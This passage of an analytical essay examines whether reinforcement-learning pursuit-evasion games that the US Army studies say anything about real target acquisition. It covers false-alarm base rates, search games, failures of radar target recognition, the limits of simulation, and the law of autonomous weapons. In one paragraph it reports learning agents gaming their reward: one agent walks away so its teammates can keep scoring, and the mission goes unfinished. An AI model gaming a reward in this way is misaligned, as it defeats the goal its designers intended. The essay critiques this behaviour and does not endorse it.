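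The third premise holds only for some targets, since a drone can often outrun the vehicle it is following. The analogy is weakest on the fourth premise. If the game's contact distance is treated as the range of a short-range sensor, each contact represents a moment when a pursuer has the evader in view. On that reading, the learned pursuers in the 2022 experiment had the evader in view at most a tenth of the time, but they knew its exact position even when it was out of view. A real robot that falls behind loses the target's position, has to search again, and must then check that the vehicle it has found is the same one. Games with a restricted field of view include the loss and the search, but not the check.

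The reward may also train pursuers to get too close to their target. A pursuer in the game earns no reward until it touches the evader, but a drone watching a vehicle has good reason to keep its distance, so that the crew doesn't notice it or shoot it down.

The better argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that the game exercises one skill useful after a target has been acquired. Much of what Sharma and colleagues write is compatible with this. They call the game an abstracted version of the task, describe their environments as highly simplified, and acknowledge that unexplored terrain and an alert target make detection and identification harder. But in their closing remarks they refer to a "pursuit-evasion (target acquisition) task", as if the two terms meant the same thing.

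The stages the game leaves out are also the ones that take up soldiers' time. Lafontaine reports that soldiers have to watch a drone's video feed for long periods while the drone flies over large areas. The programme's lead said automatic detection was "a huge hit" at the exercise because the Army had not yet fielded such a system.

### False alarms among a thousand objects

Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm for 2% of everything else:

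true detections = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false detections = 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

The system judges about 98% of the objects correctly, yet two out of three objects it flags are not targets. In general, if p is the proportion of objects that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged objects that are targets = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The table varies one feature of the example at a time.

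| | True detections | False detections | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| System detects every target | 10 | 19.8 | 34% |
| Half the false-alarm rate | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 100 targets among the 1,000 objects | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| Second, independent check of each flagged object | 9.0 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Every object is a target | 950 | 0 | 100% |

The last row describes the pursuit game. When p is 1, f drops out of the formula, so a team that would raise an alarm at every tractor gets the same score as one that never makes a mistake. The game also can't measure missed targets, because the pursuers never have to detect anything, but Sharma and colleagues warn that relying on a poorly tuned algorithm can lead to missed targets.

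Better pursuit doesn't reduce these errors and can make their consequences worse. If a team chases everything the system flags and catches 90% of what it chases, it catches about 8.6 targets and 17.8 non-targets. If it catches everything it chases, it catches about one more target and two more non-targets.

The second check in the table improves the results so much because the example assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. That improvement is the reason for a confirmation stage, although the second check also wrongly rejects about half a target on average. If both checks rely on the same misleading feature, such as a patch of ground where tanks usually park, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes and the improvement will be much smaller.

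### Searching in the dark

Some games make the pursuer search for its opponent. Isaacs introduced these search games in the last chapter of his 1965 book, and his best-known example is the princess and monster game. Both players are in a completely dark room and know its boundaries. The monster moves at a known speed, and the princess may move however she likes. Neither learns anything about the other until they come within a small capture radius, when the monster wins. The monster tries to shorten the search, and the princess tries to prolong it.

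The mathematician Shmuel Gal solved the game in the late 1970s. The princess should go to a random place in the room, stay there for a while, and then move to another random place chosen independently of the first. Moving too often makes her more likely to run into the monster, while staying too long gives it time to search the room systematically and reach her. The monster should divide the room into many narrow rectangles and repeatedly pick one at random to search, because a fixed route would let the princess slip into the parts it had just left.

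A short calculation gives the approximate length of the search. A monster with speed s and capture radius r sweeps a strip of width 2r, and so covers an area of 2rs in each unit of time. In a room of area A, a princess who follows Gal's strategy remains free for an average of about

A / (2rs).

A monster that swept the whole room without overlap would take the same time to cover it, and on average would need half that time to find a princess who never moved. Moving between hiding places therefore roughly doubles her expected time before capture.

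The same formula indicates how much searching the pursuers avoid in the Army's game. With A = 4, r = 0.125 and s = 1, a single pursuer that didn't know the evader's position would need about 16 time units, or 160 steps, to find it. Three pursuers searching separately would need about 53 steps, so most 25-step training episodes would end before any of them found the evader. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes a much smaller capture radius relative to the room and ignores inertia.

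The princess and monster game also omits parts of target acquisition. It ends at detection, so there is no chase, and the monster never has to identify whom it has found because nobody else is in the room. Gal and the biologist Jérôme Casas later combined hiding and chasing in a single model. In a small example of how the two phases interact, an evader hides on open ground or in woodland, and the pursuers have time to search only one of them. If they find the evader, they catch it 90% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in woodland.

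At equilibrium, the evader hides in the woodland three quarters of the time, and the pursuers look there equally often. The overall chance of a catch is then 22.5%. If training doubled the pursuers' success in woodland to 60%, that chance would rise to 36%. But even pursuers that never failed in a chase would catch the evader only half the time, because they would look in the wrong place the other half. This limit is absent from a game that starts with the evader in plain view.

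### Decoys and bystanders

To restore identification, a game needs objects that pursuers should leave alone. One could add nine bystanders to the Army's square, make them the same size as the evader with similar movements, and remove the label that now identifies each agent to the pursuers. Each pursuer would instead receive an uncertain signal about every agent it can see, which would become clearer at short range. Pursuers would then have to approach an agent to find out what it is, and a team might learn to send one member to look while the others guard the likely escape routes.

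Touching a bystander would have to cost something. If a correct contact earns 10 points and a wrong one costs c, a pursuer that believes it has found the evader with probability q should make contact only if

10q > c(1 − q).

In the example with 1,000 objects, q is 0.32 after one alarm, so acting at once is worthwhile only if c, the penalty for a mistake, is below about 4.8 points. A second independent check raises q to 0.96 and that limit to about 228 points. The value of c determines whether the pursuers learn to confirm a target before they act. The standard game effectively sets c to zero and gives the pursuers nothing to confirm.

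Decoys would test something slightly different from bystanders, because the evader controls them and can learn when to use them, whereas bystanders act independently. Chasing a decoy mainly wastes the pursuer's time, while catching a bystander mainly harms the bystander. A useful experiment would report lost time, harm to bystanders and missed evaders separately instead of adding them into one reward. It would also let evaders learn to hide among bystanders, because a real target has many ways to avoid recognition besides running away.

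The hardest part of such a design would be choosing realistic errors. Research on automatic target recognition suggests that real errors are much more systematic than the independent, random ones the simplest simulator would generate.

### Automatic target recognition outside its test data

Much of the public evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite and works at night and through cloud. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, describe the classical system, which dates from 1993. It first discards the parts of a large image that obviously contain no target, then separates real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter, and then works out what each target is. Radar researchers call the last step classification, but it corresponds to identification in the Army's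 list. The survey concludes that using such systems in real operations "remains challenging", despite decades of progress.

MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the standard test for more than 25 years. Neural networks now identify the correct type about 99% of the time. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer collection that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. It reports that the best methods reached about 96% when the training and test images came from the same surroundings. The ten methods scored between 12.9% and 33.6% when they were trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes.

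Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, investigated why. Shaya trained one type of network on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images showing only a square around the vehicle, then tested each network on the same kind of images it was trained on.

| Network sees | MSTAR | Newer collection, same surroundings | Newer collection, new surroundings |
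|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A network can therefore identify most of the MSTAR vehicles from the background alone, because the ground around each type differs in some consistent way. This doesn't prove that a network trained on whole images relies on the ground, since it might use only the vehicle. The last column is stronger evidence that it does. In new surroundings, accuracy rose by 8 points when most of the background was missing, so the background must have been misleading the network whose images included it. The gain may understate the problem, because the squares were 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle only about 45, so a good deal of ground remained.

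The change of surroundings probably accounts for only part of the drop from the high scores to the low ones. The newer collection's standard test splits its images at random between training and testing, and Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. Some of the 90.8% may therefore reflect test images that closely resemble training images, a problem that doesn't affect the low scores.

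A larger model trained on about 180,000 radar images didn't solve the problem. In familiar surroundings, it matched the ordinary network on whole images and scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was blanked out. In new surroundings, it scored 16.8%. The comparison covers only one model of this kind, trained in one way. In the original benchmark, the two models ranked in the opposite order in new surroundings, though both scored below 20%.

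Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. Shaya held the number of training images constant and varied the angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Training on more angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

The most worrying result concerns gaps in the reference library. With a 45-degree gap, the network recognised 22.4% of vehicles when it had no training images of any type from the test angle. When it had them for 30 of the 40 types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. It did well on those 30 types, so a user could easily conclude that it worked at that angle. In terms of the earlier example, these mistakes are not independent, and a second image from the same angle would probably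 produce the same wrong answer.

Shaya describes these answers as confident, but the experiment's results show only which name the network chose, not how certain it was. The network also could not answer "unknown", and one that could might do better. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes passing an image to a human analyst whenever the library has no entry from a nearby angle.

Simulated images might fill such gaps more cheaply than new flights, but *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that networks trained on them don't generalise well to real images, and attributes this at least partly to simplifications in the simulation. The paper proposes combining two simulators that work on different principles, which together might cover more of what real radar produces.

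None of these scores can be used directly in the base-rate formula. The networks received small images that each contained one vehicle, so detection and location were already done. Accuracy over 40 types is also a poor measure of how well a network tells targets from non-targets, since confusing two models of van is less serious than mistaking a bus for a tank. The scores also come from public research systems, and armed forces may have better ones that they don't describe.

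The Army's publicly described work on target recognition is at an early stage. In November 2025, the 4th Infantry Division tried it out on a drone's video feed during an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a press call, the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the team had spent a week training the models on old vehicles used as targets in the impact area. The system then identified one as a tank, which generated a fire mission.

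This was a useful test of whether recognition, communications and artillery could work together. It was an easy test of recognition, because the models had been trained on the same vehicles in the same area, and the MSTAR results suggest that familiar surroundings can raise a score considerably. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reports that the system was good at identifying one target, and that telling several apart was the next step. Ellis said the system passes some cases to a human, but neither account gives a rate of missed targets or false alarms.

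## Whether results in the game carry over to a battlefield

Suppose a force has already found a target and identified it correctly, so that only the chase remains. To rely on the Army's experiments, it still has to assume that what happened in an empty square on a computer will happen again in a real place, against people who want to win. Written out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. The game isolates a structure that real engagements share, such as several slow agents facing a faster one that reacts to them.
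2. The findings depend on that structure, and not on incidental features such as the size of the square.
3. Nothing that the game leaves out would reverse the findings.
4. The findings therefore hold, at least in direction, in real engagements.

Some findings depend on this argument much more than others. The claim that learned pursuers make more contacts than interceptors predicts which team will do better, so it needs every premise. Barton and colleagues found that a team can score well with hardly any measurable coordination, which is a counterexample to the common assumption that successful teams coordinate. Anyone who infers coordination from success on a battlefield has to explain why the counterexample doesn't apply there, even if the battlefield looks nothing like the game.

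### How much of a battle is a chase

In their 2021 survey for the Army Research Laboratory, Fernandez and colleagues describe strategic maneuver as agents coordinating their actions to reach a common goal by overcoming an adversary. That description is broad enough to cover both the pursuit game and a football match. In their more informative example scenario, an enemy uses long-range rockets to keep friendly forces far from the front. Friendly forces locate the launchers from the air and space, strike them before they can move away, and send ground units through the gap.

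This scenario somewhat resembles a pursuit, because the launchers relocate and the strike has to arrive within a narrow window. But the friendly side succeeds through timing and reach. Most of its units never go near a launcher, and the enemy attacks them throughout. Fernandez and colleagues add that the learning methods needed for such a scenario "have not been tested or may not yet exist."

A pursuit-evasion game is much closer in structure to a drone chasing another drone, or a group of robots following a vehicle, than to some other engagements. Anyone who cites a result from the game should therefore name the engagement they have in mind.

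### The case for keeping the game simple

A simple game allows experiments that nobody could run in the field. Sharma and colleagues kept one evader fixed and changed only its pursuers. The tests for coordination replay the same moment with one teammate moved, which no commander can do with a real battle.

Simulated chases are also easier to repeat than real ones. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew their real drones 42 times, while Gavin and Bronz simulated 10,000 episodes for every pairing. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way after 42 trials, and about 1 point after 10,000. The difference is even greater for rare failures, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 chases has about a 4% chance of appearing in 42 flights.

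Finally, experimenters know what simple opponents will do. They can explain with a few lines of geometry why three chasers cannot catch a circling evader, and in very small games they can compute the best possible score.

The obvious objection is that the findings may depend on the simplifications. Asher and colleagues offered a way to find out in 2018, when they proposed adding military features to the game one at a time and measuring what changed. Others have since done something comparable for several of their proposals, though not always with the Army in mind:

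| Proposed change | What it might stand for | Comparable work since |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the arena in steps | A target with more room to escape | Two arena sizes in the one-against-one drone study by Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz |
| Vary all the pursuers' speeds together, or the evader's | Slow, heavy vehicles or fast drones | Grupen and colleagues slowed pursuers to 60% of the evader's speed |
| Give the pursuers different speeds from one another | A team of mixed vehicles | – |
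| Add a second evader | An enemy team, or two targets to catch within a deadline | Akinmolayan and colleagues' four pursuers against three evaders |
| Make one evader a decoy | A catch that doesn't complete the mission | – |
| Add barriers | Buildings and walls | Drone chases among columns and walls |
| Add ground that slows, stops or destroys an agent | Injury and hidden explosives | – |

The dashes mark features missing from all the experiments described so far. Most of these features would make a catch harmful or misleading, while most of the steps researchers have taken make it harder. Different groups took those steps using different vehicles, rewards and algorithms, so they don't form the series of controlled comparisons that Asher and colleagues wanted.

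Asher and colleagues expected the time to a catch to grow as a power of the arena's dimensions, until at some size a catch became nearly impossible. The geometry suggests that this change could be abrupt. If one ignores acceleration, enlarging the square arena has the same effect as shrinking the distance that counts as contact, except that everything takes longer. At a contact distance of zero, a faster evader can always escape. A power law might therefore fit small arenas well but fail completely in larger ones, and a laboratory that tested only small arenas would then predict catches that never happen.

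Adding one feature at a time can also miss failures that only occur when features are combined. Suppose the pursuers have 10 seconds and each catch takes 4. If they catch a decoy first, they still catch the real target after 8 seconds. If there is no decoy but obstacles lengthen each catch to 6 seconds, they also succeed. With both a decoy and obstacles, catching the decoy first means they need 12 seconds and fail. Six features that are either present or absent make 64 combinations, so five training runs for each would total 320. That takes a lot of computing but is much more feasible than 320 field exercises.

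### When catching the evader is the wrong goal

In the Army's game, a pursuer's goal is always to make more contacts. But soldiers may have to stop a chase to protect a convoy or hold a bridge, and their orders may change on the way.

In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) tested how much the goal matters. They used a combat simulation on a board of hexagons, with several types of unit and terrain. In one scenario, two blue units faced a scripted red unit that shot back, and blue could earn a bonus for each turn it occupied a city.

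When the city was worth nothing, the blue units approached red together, destroyed it and stayed where they were. When the city was worth 60 points a turn, they ignored red and went straight to the city. All five trained agents scored 600 points this way, whereas fighting first would have earned at most 340. At 20 points a turn, the best plan depended on which blue unit red attacked first. Only three of the five agents found that plan. The other two settled on a worse plan early in training and kept it.

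Pursuers could rank very differently if the goal changed. For example, the learned team might be the worst choice for guarding a city, because a clever evader could lure it away.

A policy can serve more than one goal if an input specifies which goal applies. In *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents to React to an Ambush for Military Simulations*, Aris, Ustun and Kumar (2024) gave their agents one extra input, which was 1 when they should charge through enemy fire and 0 when they should flee, and the agents learned to do both. The researchers hope that a commanding agent could eventually set such goals for its subordinates, but they don't know whether the approach works with more goals or harder tasks.

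Another of their scenarios shows how easily a reward can diverge from the intended goal. Three agents had to reach a location while staying hidden from an enemy. They earned points for waiting there, and the episode ended once all three had arrived. One agent learned to walk in the opposite direction so that its two teammates could keep collecting points until time ran out. The agents were cooperating, but they did not complete the mission. The Army's pursuit game has a similar incentive, because pursuers keep scoring while they stay in contact with the evader.

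### Losses among the pursuers

In the game, a pursuer can touch the evader without risk. If each contact instead carried a 5% risk of losing the pursuer that made it, the learned team would average 60 contacts before losing its third and last pursuer, even if the survivors remained just as effective. The team made almost 100 contacts per episode in Sharma and colleagues' tests, so it would usually be wiped out before the episode ended. The three interceptors, with 1.38 contacts per episode, would lose one pursuer in about every 14 episodes.

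Both teams would make 20 contacts for each pursuer lost, although a commander who cared mainly about total contacts would still prefer the learned team. If pursuers could be lost during training, they would presumably also learn to behave differently. Cannon and Goericke's units learned to enter the enemy's range on the same turn, which kept their casualties low, and to hold artillery at the back. A team that had learned to keep its distance might make fewer contacts than the Army's pursuers and still be much more useful.

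Penalising risk in the reward doesn't reliably make agents sensibly cautious. When Aris and colleagues penalised agents for being visible, the agents tended to stop moving, because exploring exposed them. A reward for staying hidden worked somewhat better, but the researchers had to balance it carefully against the reward for progress. Learning became more stable when the enemy could shoot, which is a reason to simulate the danger itself instead of penalising it in the reward.

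### Teams that grow, shrink and mix

If one pursuer is lost, the other two must rely on a policy trained only for teams of three. Each pursuer's network takes the relative positions of two teammates as input, so the missing teammate's position has to be replaced with some other value. Zeros would place that teammate at the pursuer's own position. The policy would still produce an acceleration, but its test scores against the evader would be a poor guide to how well the remaining pair would do.

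The Army laboratory recognised this problem in its 2021 assessment. Fernandez and colleagues sort the shortcomings of current methods into three groups:

- **Data.** There may be too little because the situation is new, or noise or an adversary may have corrupted it.
- **Computing.** Forces in the field have limited resources, while learning and planning for many agents demand a lot.
- **Generalisation.** Policies fail when goals, capabilities or the make-up of the team differ from those in training.

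Fernandez and colleagues' scenario involves more than 40 agents of different kinds, well beyond MADDPG's limit of about a dozen. In the published game, a critic's input would grow from 46 numbers for four agents to 334 for twelve and 3,358 for forty, plus every agent's actions. Much of this is repetition, because the positions and velocities of forty agents take only 160 numbers. Removing the repetition would help, but policies would still need a way to adapt when a teammate is replaced by one with different abilities. Fernandez and colleagues warn that such changes may require retraining, and that frequent retraining would make rapid maneuver unlikely.

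One reported result is more hopeful. A policy trained with multi-agent transformer soft double Q-learning on four agents tracking four targets also worked with 1,000 agents, without further training. The method uses a rule of thumb to reduce each agent's large set of observations to something resembling what it saw in training. Agents can join or leave while the rest carry on.

This shows that a team far larger than the one in training need not be a problem in itself. But tracking many targets probably divides into small local tasks more easily than a battle does. As Fernandez and colleagues present it, the result also doesn't involve a mixed team or an enemy trying to break the team up, so it doesn't address the objections to transfer other than the number of agents.

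Changing teams remained a difficulty five years later. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers and listed changing team size, delayed messages and lost data among the factors that affect coordination. They recommend stating the assumed team sizes in evaluations. Spacecraft usually cooperate without being attacked, so coordination should be harder on a battlefield. Most of the evidence they reviewed came from simulation, as it does for pursuit games.

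### Deception and jamming

The pursuers in the Army's game don't send messages, so an enemy has no radio link to jam. But they depend on perfect position information, and on a battlefield some of it would have to come from teammates. Lu and colleagues note in their spacecraft survey that centralised training doesn't supply that information during play.

Grupen and colleagues found that pursuers do better when they can see their teammates, but jamming could reverse that advantage. If teammates' positions arrived late or not at all, a team that had learned to rely on them might do worse than three pursuers that had always hunted independently. An experimenter could test this in the existing game by cutting off the information at random moments.

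Deception threatens the learned pursuers' lead more directly. Fernandez and colleagues suggest training teams to exploit an adversary's doctrine, its established tactics and procedures. This could work well against an enemy that follows its doctrine, but it would also give the enemy a reason to do so until the important moment and then depart from it. In the street games of Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, an unfamiliar route was enough to defeat one learned team completely.

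Scripted pursuers can also be deceived, since an interceptor always steers as if the evader will hold its course. Deception could therefore reverse the teams' ranking or widen the gap between them, depending on which team the evader has had time to study.

### What richer simulations cost

Replacing the pursuit game with a simulation that contains more of these things might solve the problem, but it would also lose some of the game's advantages, as Cannon and Goericke's thesis illustrates.

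The researchers' scenarios were small enough that they could work out the best possible result by hand and check whether the agents achieved it. They trained five agents on five maps that differed only in the location of the city. All five agents played perfectly on four of the maps, but only one did so on the fifth, even though that map required the same tactic as one of the others with the two units' roles swapped. The other four agents went straight to the city and earned 384 points instead of 436 or 484, a shortfall that might have gone unnoticed if the best result had not been known.

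The results were less clear when both sides learned. Cannon and Goericke trained blue against the script that shot back, then trained a red unit against that blue agent. Red moved into positions that blue had never encountered, and blue began to act more or less at random. A new blue agent trained against a randomly moving enemy coped little better. Blue had twice as many units and better cover, but one red agent learned to meet it at the city and usually won because blue typically didn't shoot back. Two other red agents took up a defensive position and never attacked.

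After further changes, two new red agents always moved south, regardless of what blue did. The only reasonable explanation Cannon and Goericke could find was a mistake in their code, and they did not have time to train another agent.

Their largest scenario pitted twelve blue units of several types against six red ones, with too many possible actions for them to calculate the best result. If each unit can stay put or choose any of the 18 hexagons within two steps, two units have 361 combinations in a turn, while twelve have about 2 × 10¹⁵. The trained agents seemed competent, destroying most of the red units and often taking the city. Their scores levelled off at nearly 400 points, but nobody can tell how close that was to the best possible score. Giving the network extra information about unit types and terrain made no clear difference, and it is equally hard to tell why.

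The thesis concludes that agents can learn optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in each scenario. That is fair for most of the small scenarios, but the evidence doesn't support it for the largest, or for contests in which both sides learn.

A more detailed simulation can also lack the right details. Cannon and Goericke added casualties, terrain and several kinds of unit, but the network still received the position of every enemy unit. We might learn more about target acquisition by adding a decoy to the Army's plain square than by adding another type of tank to their board. Detailed simulations are probably better used to check specific findings from simple ones, such as whether learned pursuers still beat interceptors once contact is dangerous.

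### Bystanders, law and human command

When bystanders are present, success requires identifying the right target as well as catching it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, in which US Army Rangers mistook other people for the enemy. Better pursuit would not have prevented that error. Ramos uses the experience to argue for human judgment in decisions about force, although it also shows that human judgment can be wrong.

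The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon's sensors trigger a strike when something fits a general target profile, so the user can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where (ICRC, 2026). A pursuer in the game also engages without human intervention, but there is only one evader, so the game leaves out target selection, which concerns the ICRC most.

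The laws of war apply to this choice. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to avoid civilian harm (precautions). A 2023 report by a UN group of governmental experts, quoted in an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General, concluded that upholding these duties requires control over autonomous weapons.

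One might try to train the duties into a policy by attaching a cost to every violation. Lu and colleagues' survey explains why this is harder than it sounds. A penalty in the reward encourages compliance without enforcing it, because enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. A stricter approach, the constrained Markov decision process, sets a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d,

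where r is the reward and c the cost at each step. The limit applies to the average, however. If c is 1 for every wrongful attack and d is 0.01, a policy may make one such attack per hundred missions and still satisfy the constraint exactly. The duty to distinguish applies to each attack, and a good record in the other 99 doesn't excuse the hundredth.

Designers can also put a separate filter between the policy and the vehicle to block or change forbidden actions. Researchers already do this with spacecraft, for instance to enforce a speed limit. Speed is easy to measure, but it is often hard to tell whether someone is a civilian, so a filter meant to protect civilians would be only as good as the identification it relies on. The filter would also change the pursuer's performance. Lu and colleagues stress that results for such hybrids apply to the complete system and not to the learned policy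 alone, so a pursuer's score in the game doesn't predict how it would do with the filter in place.

Waiting for human approval could similarly reduce the benefit of faster pursuit. In the small arena used by Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, the learned pursuer's mean time against the learned evader was 3.78 seconds, 29% less than the 5.29 seconds for pure pursuit. If a person needed ten seconds to confirm each target before the chase began, the totals would be 13.78 and 15.29 seconds, a difference of 10%. A pursuer that could reliably follow a target while a person decided might then be more useful than one that caught it a second sooner.

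*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. Fernandez and colleagues cautioned in 2021 that one could not simply expect a team of autonomous machines to complete a mission without human oversight or intervention, because the systems were not good enough. This technical reason may weaken as the systems improve, but the legal duties will remain.

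There is still disagreement about what human command should mean in practice. Tan (2026) discusses the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Red Cross wants new international law that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the rest, according to Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*.

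A United Nations conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and to a rule requiring consensus among the 128 member states. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

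The conference asked the group of governmental experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Until states settle the rules for human command, researchers who want to add it to a pursuit game will have to choose their own version, and a team of agents that does well under one version may fail under another.
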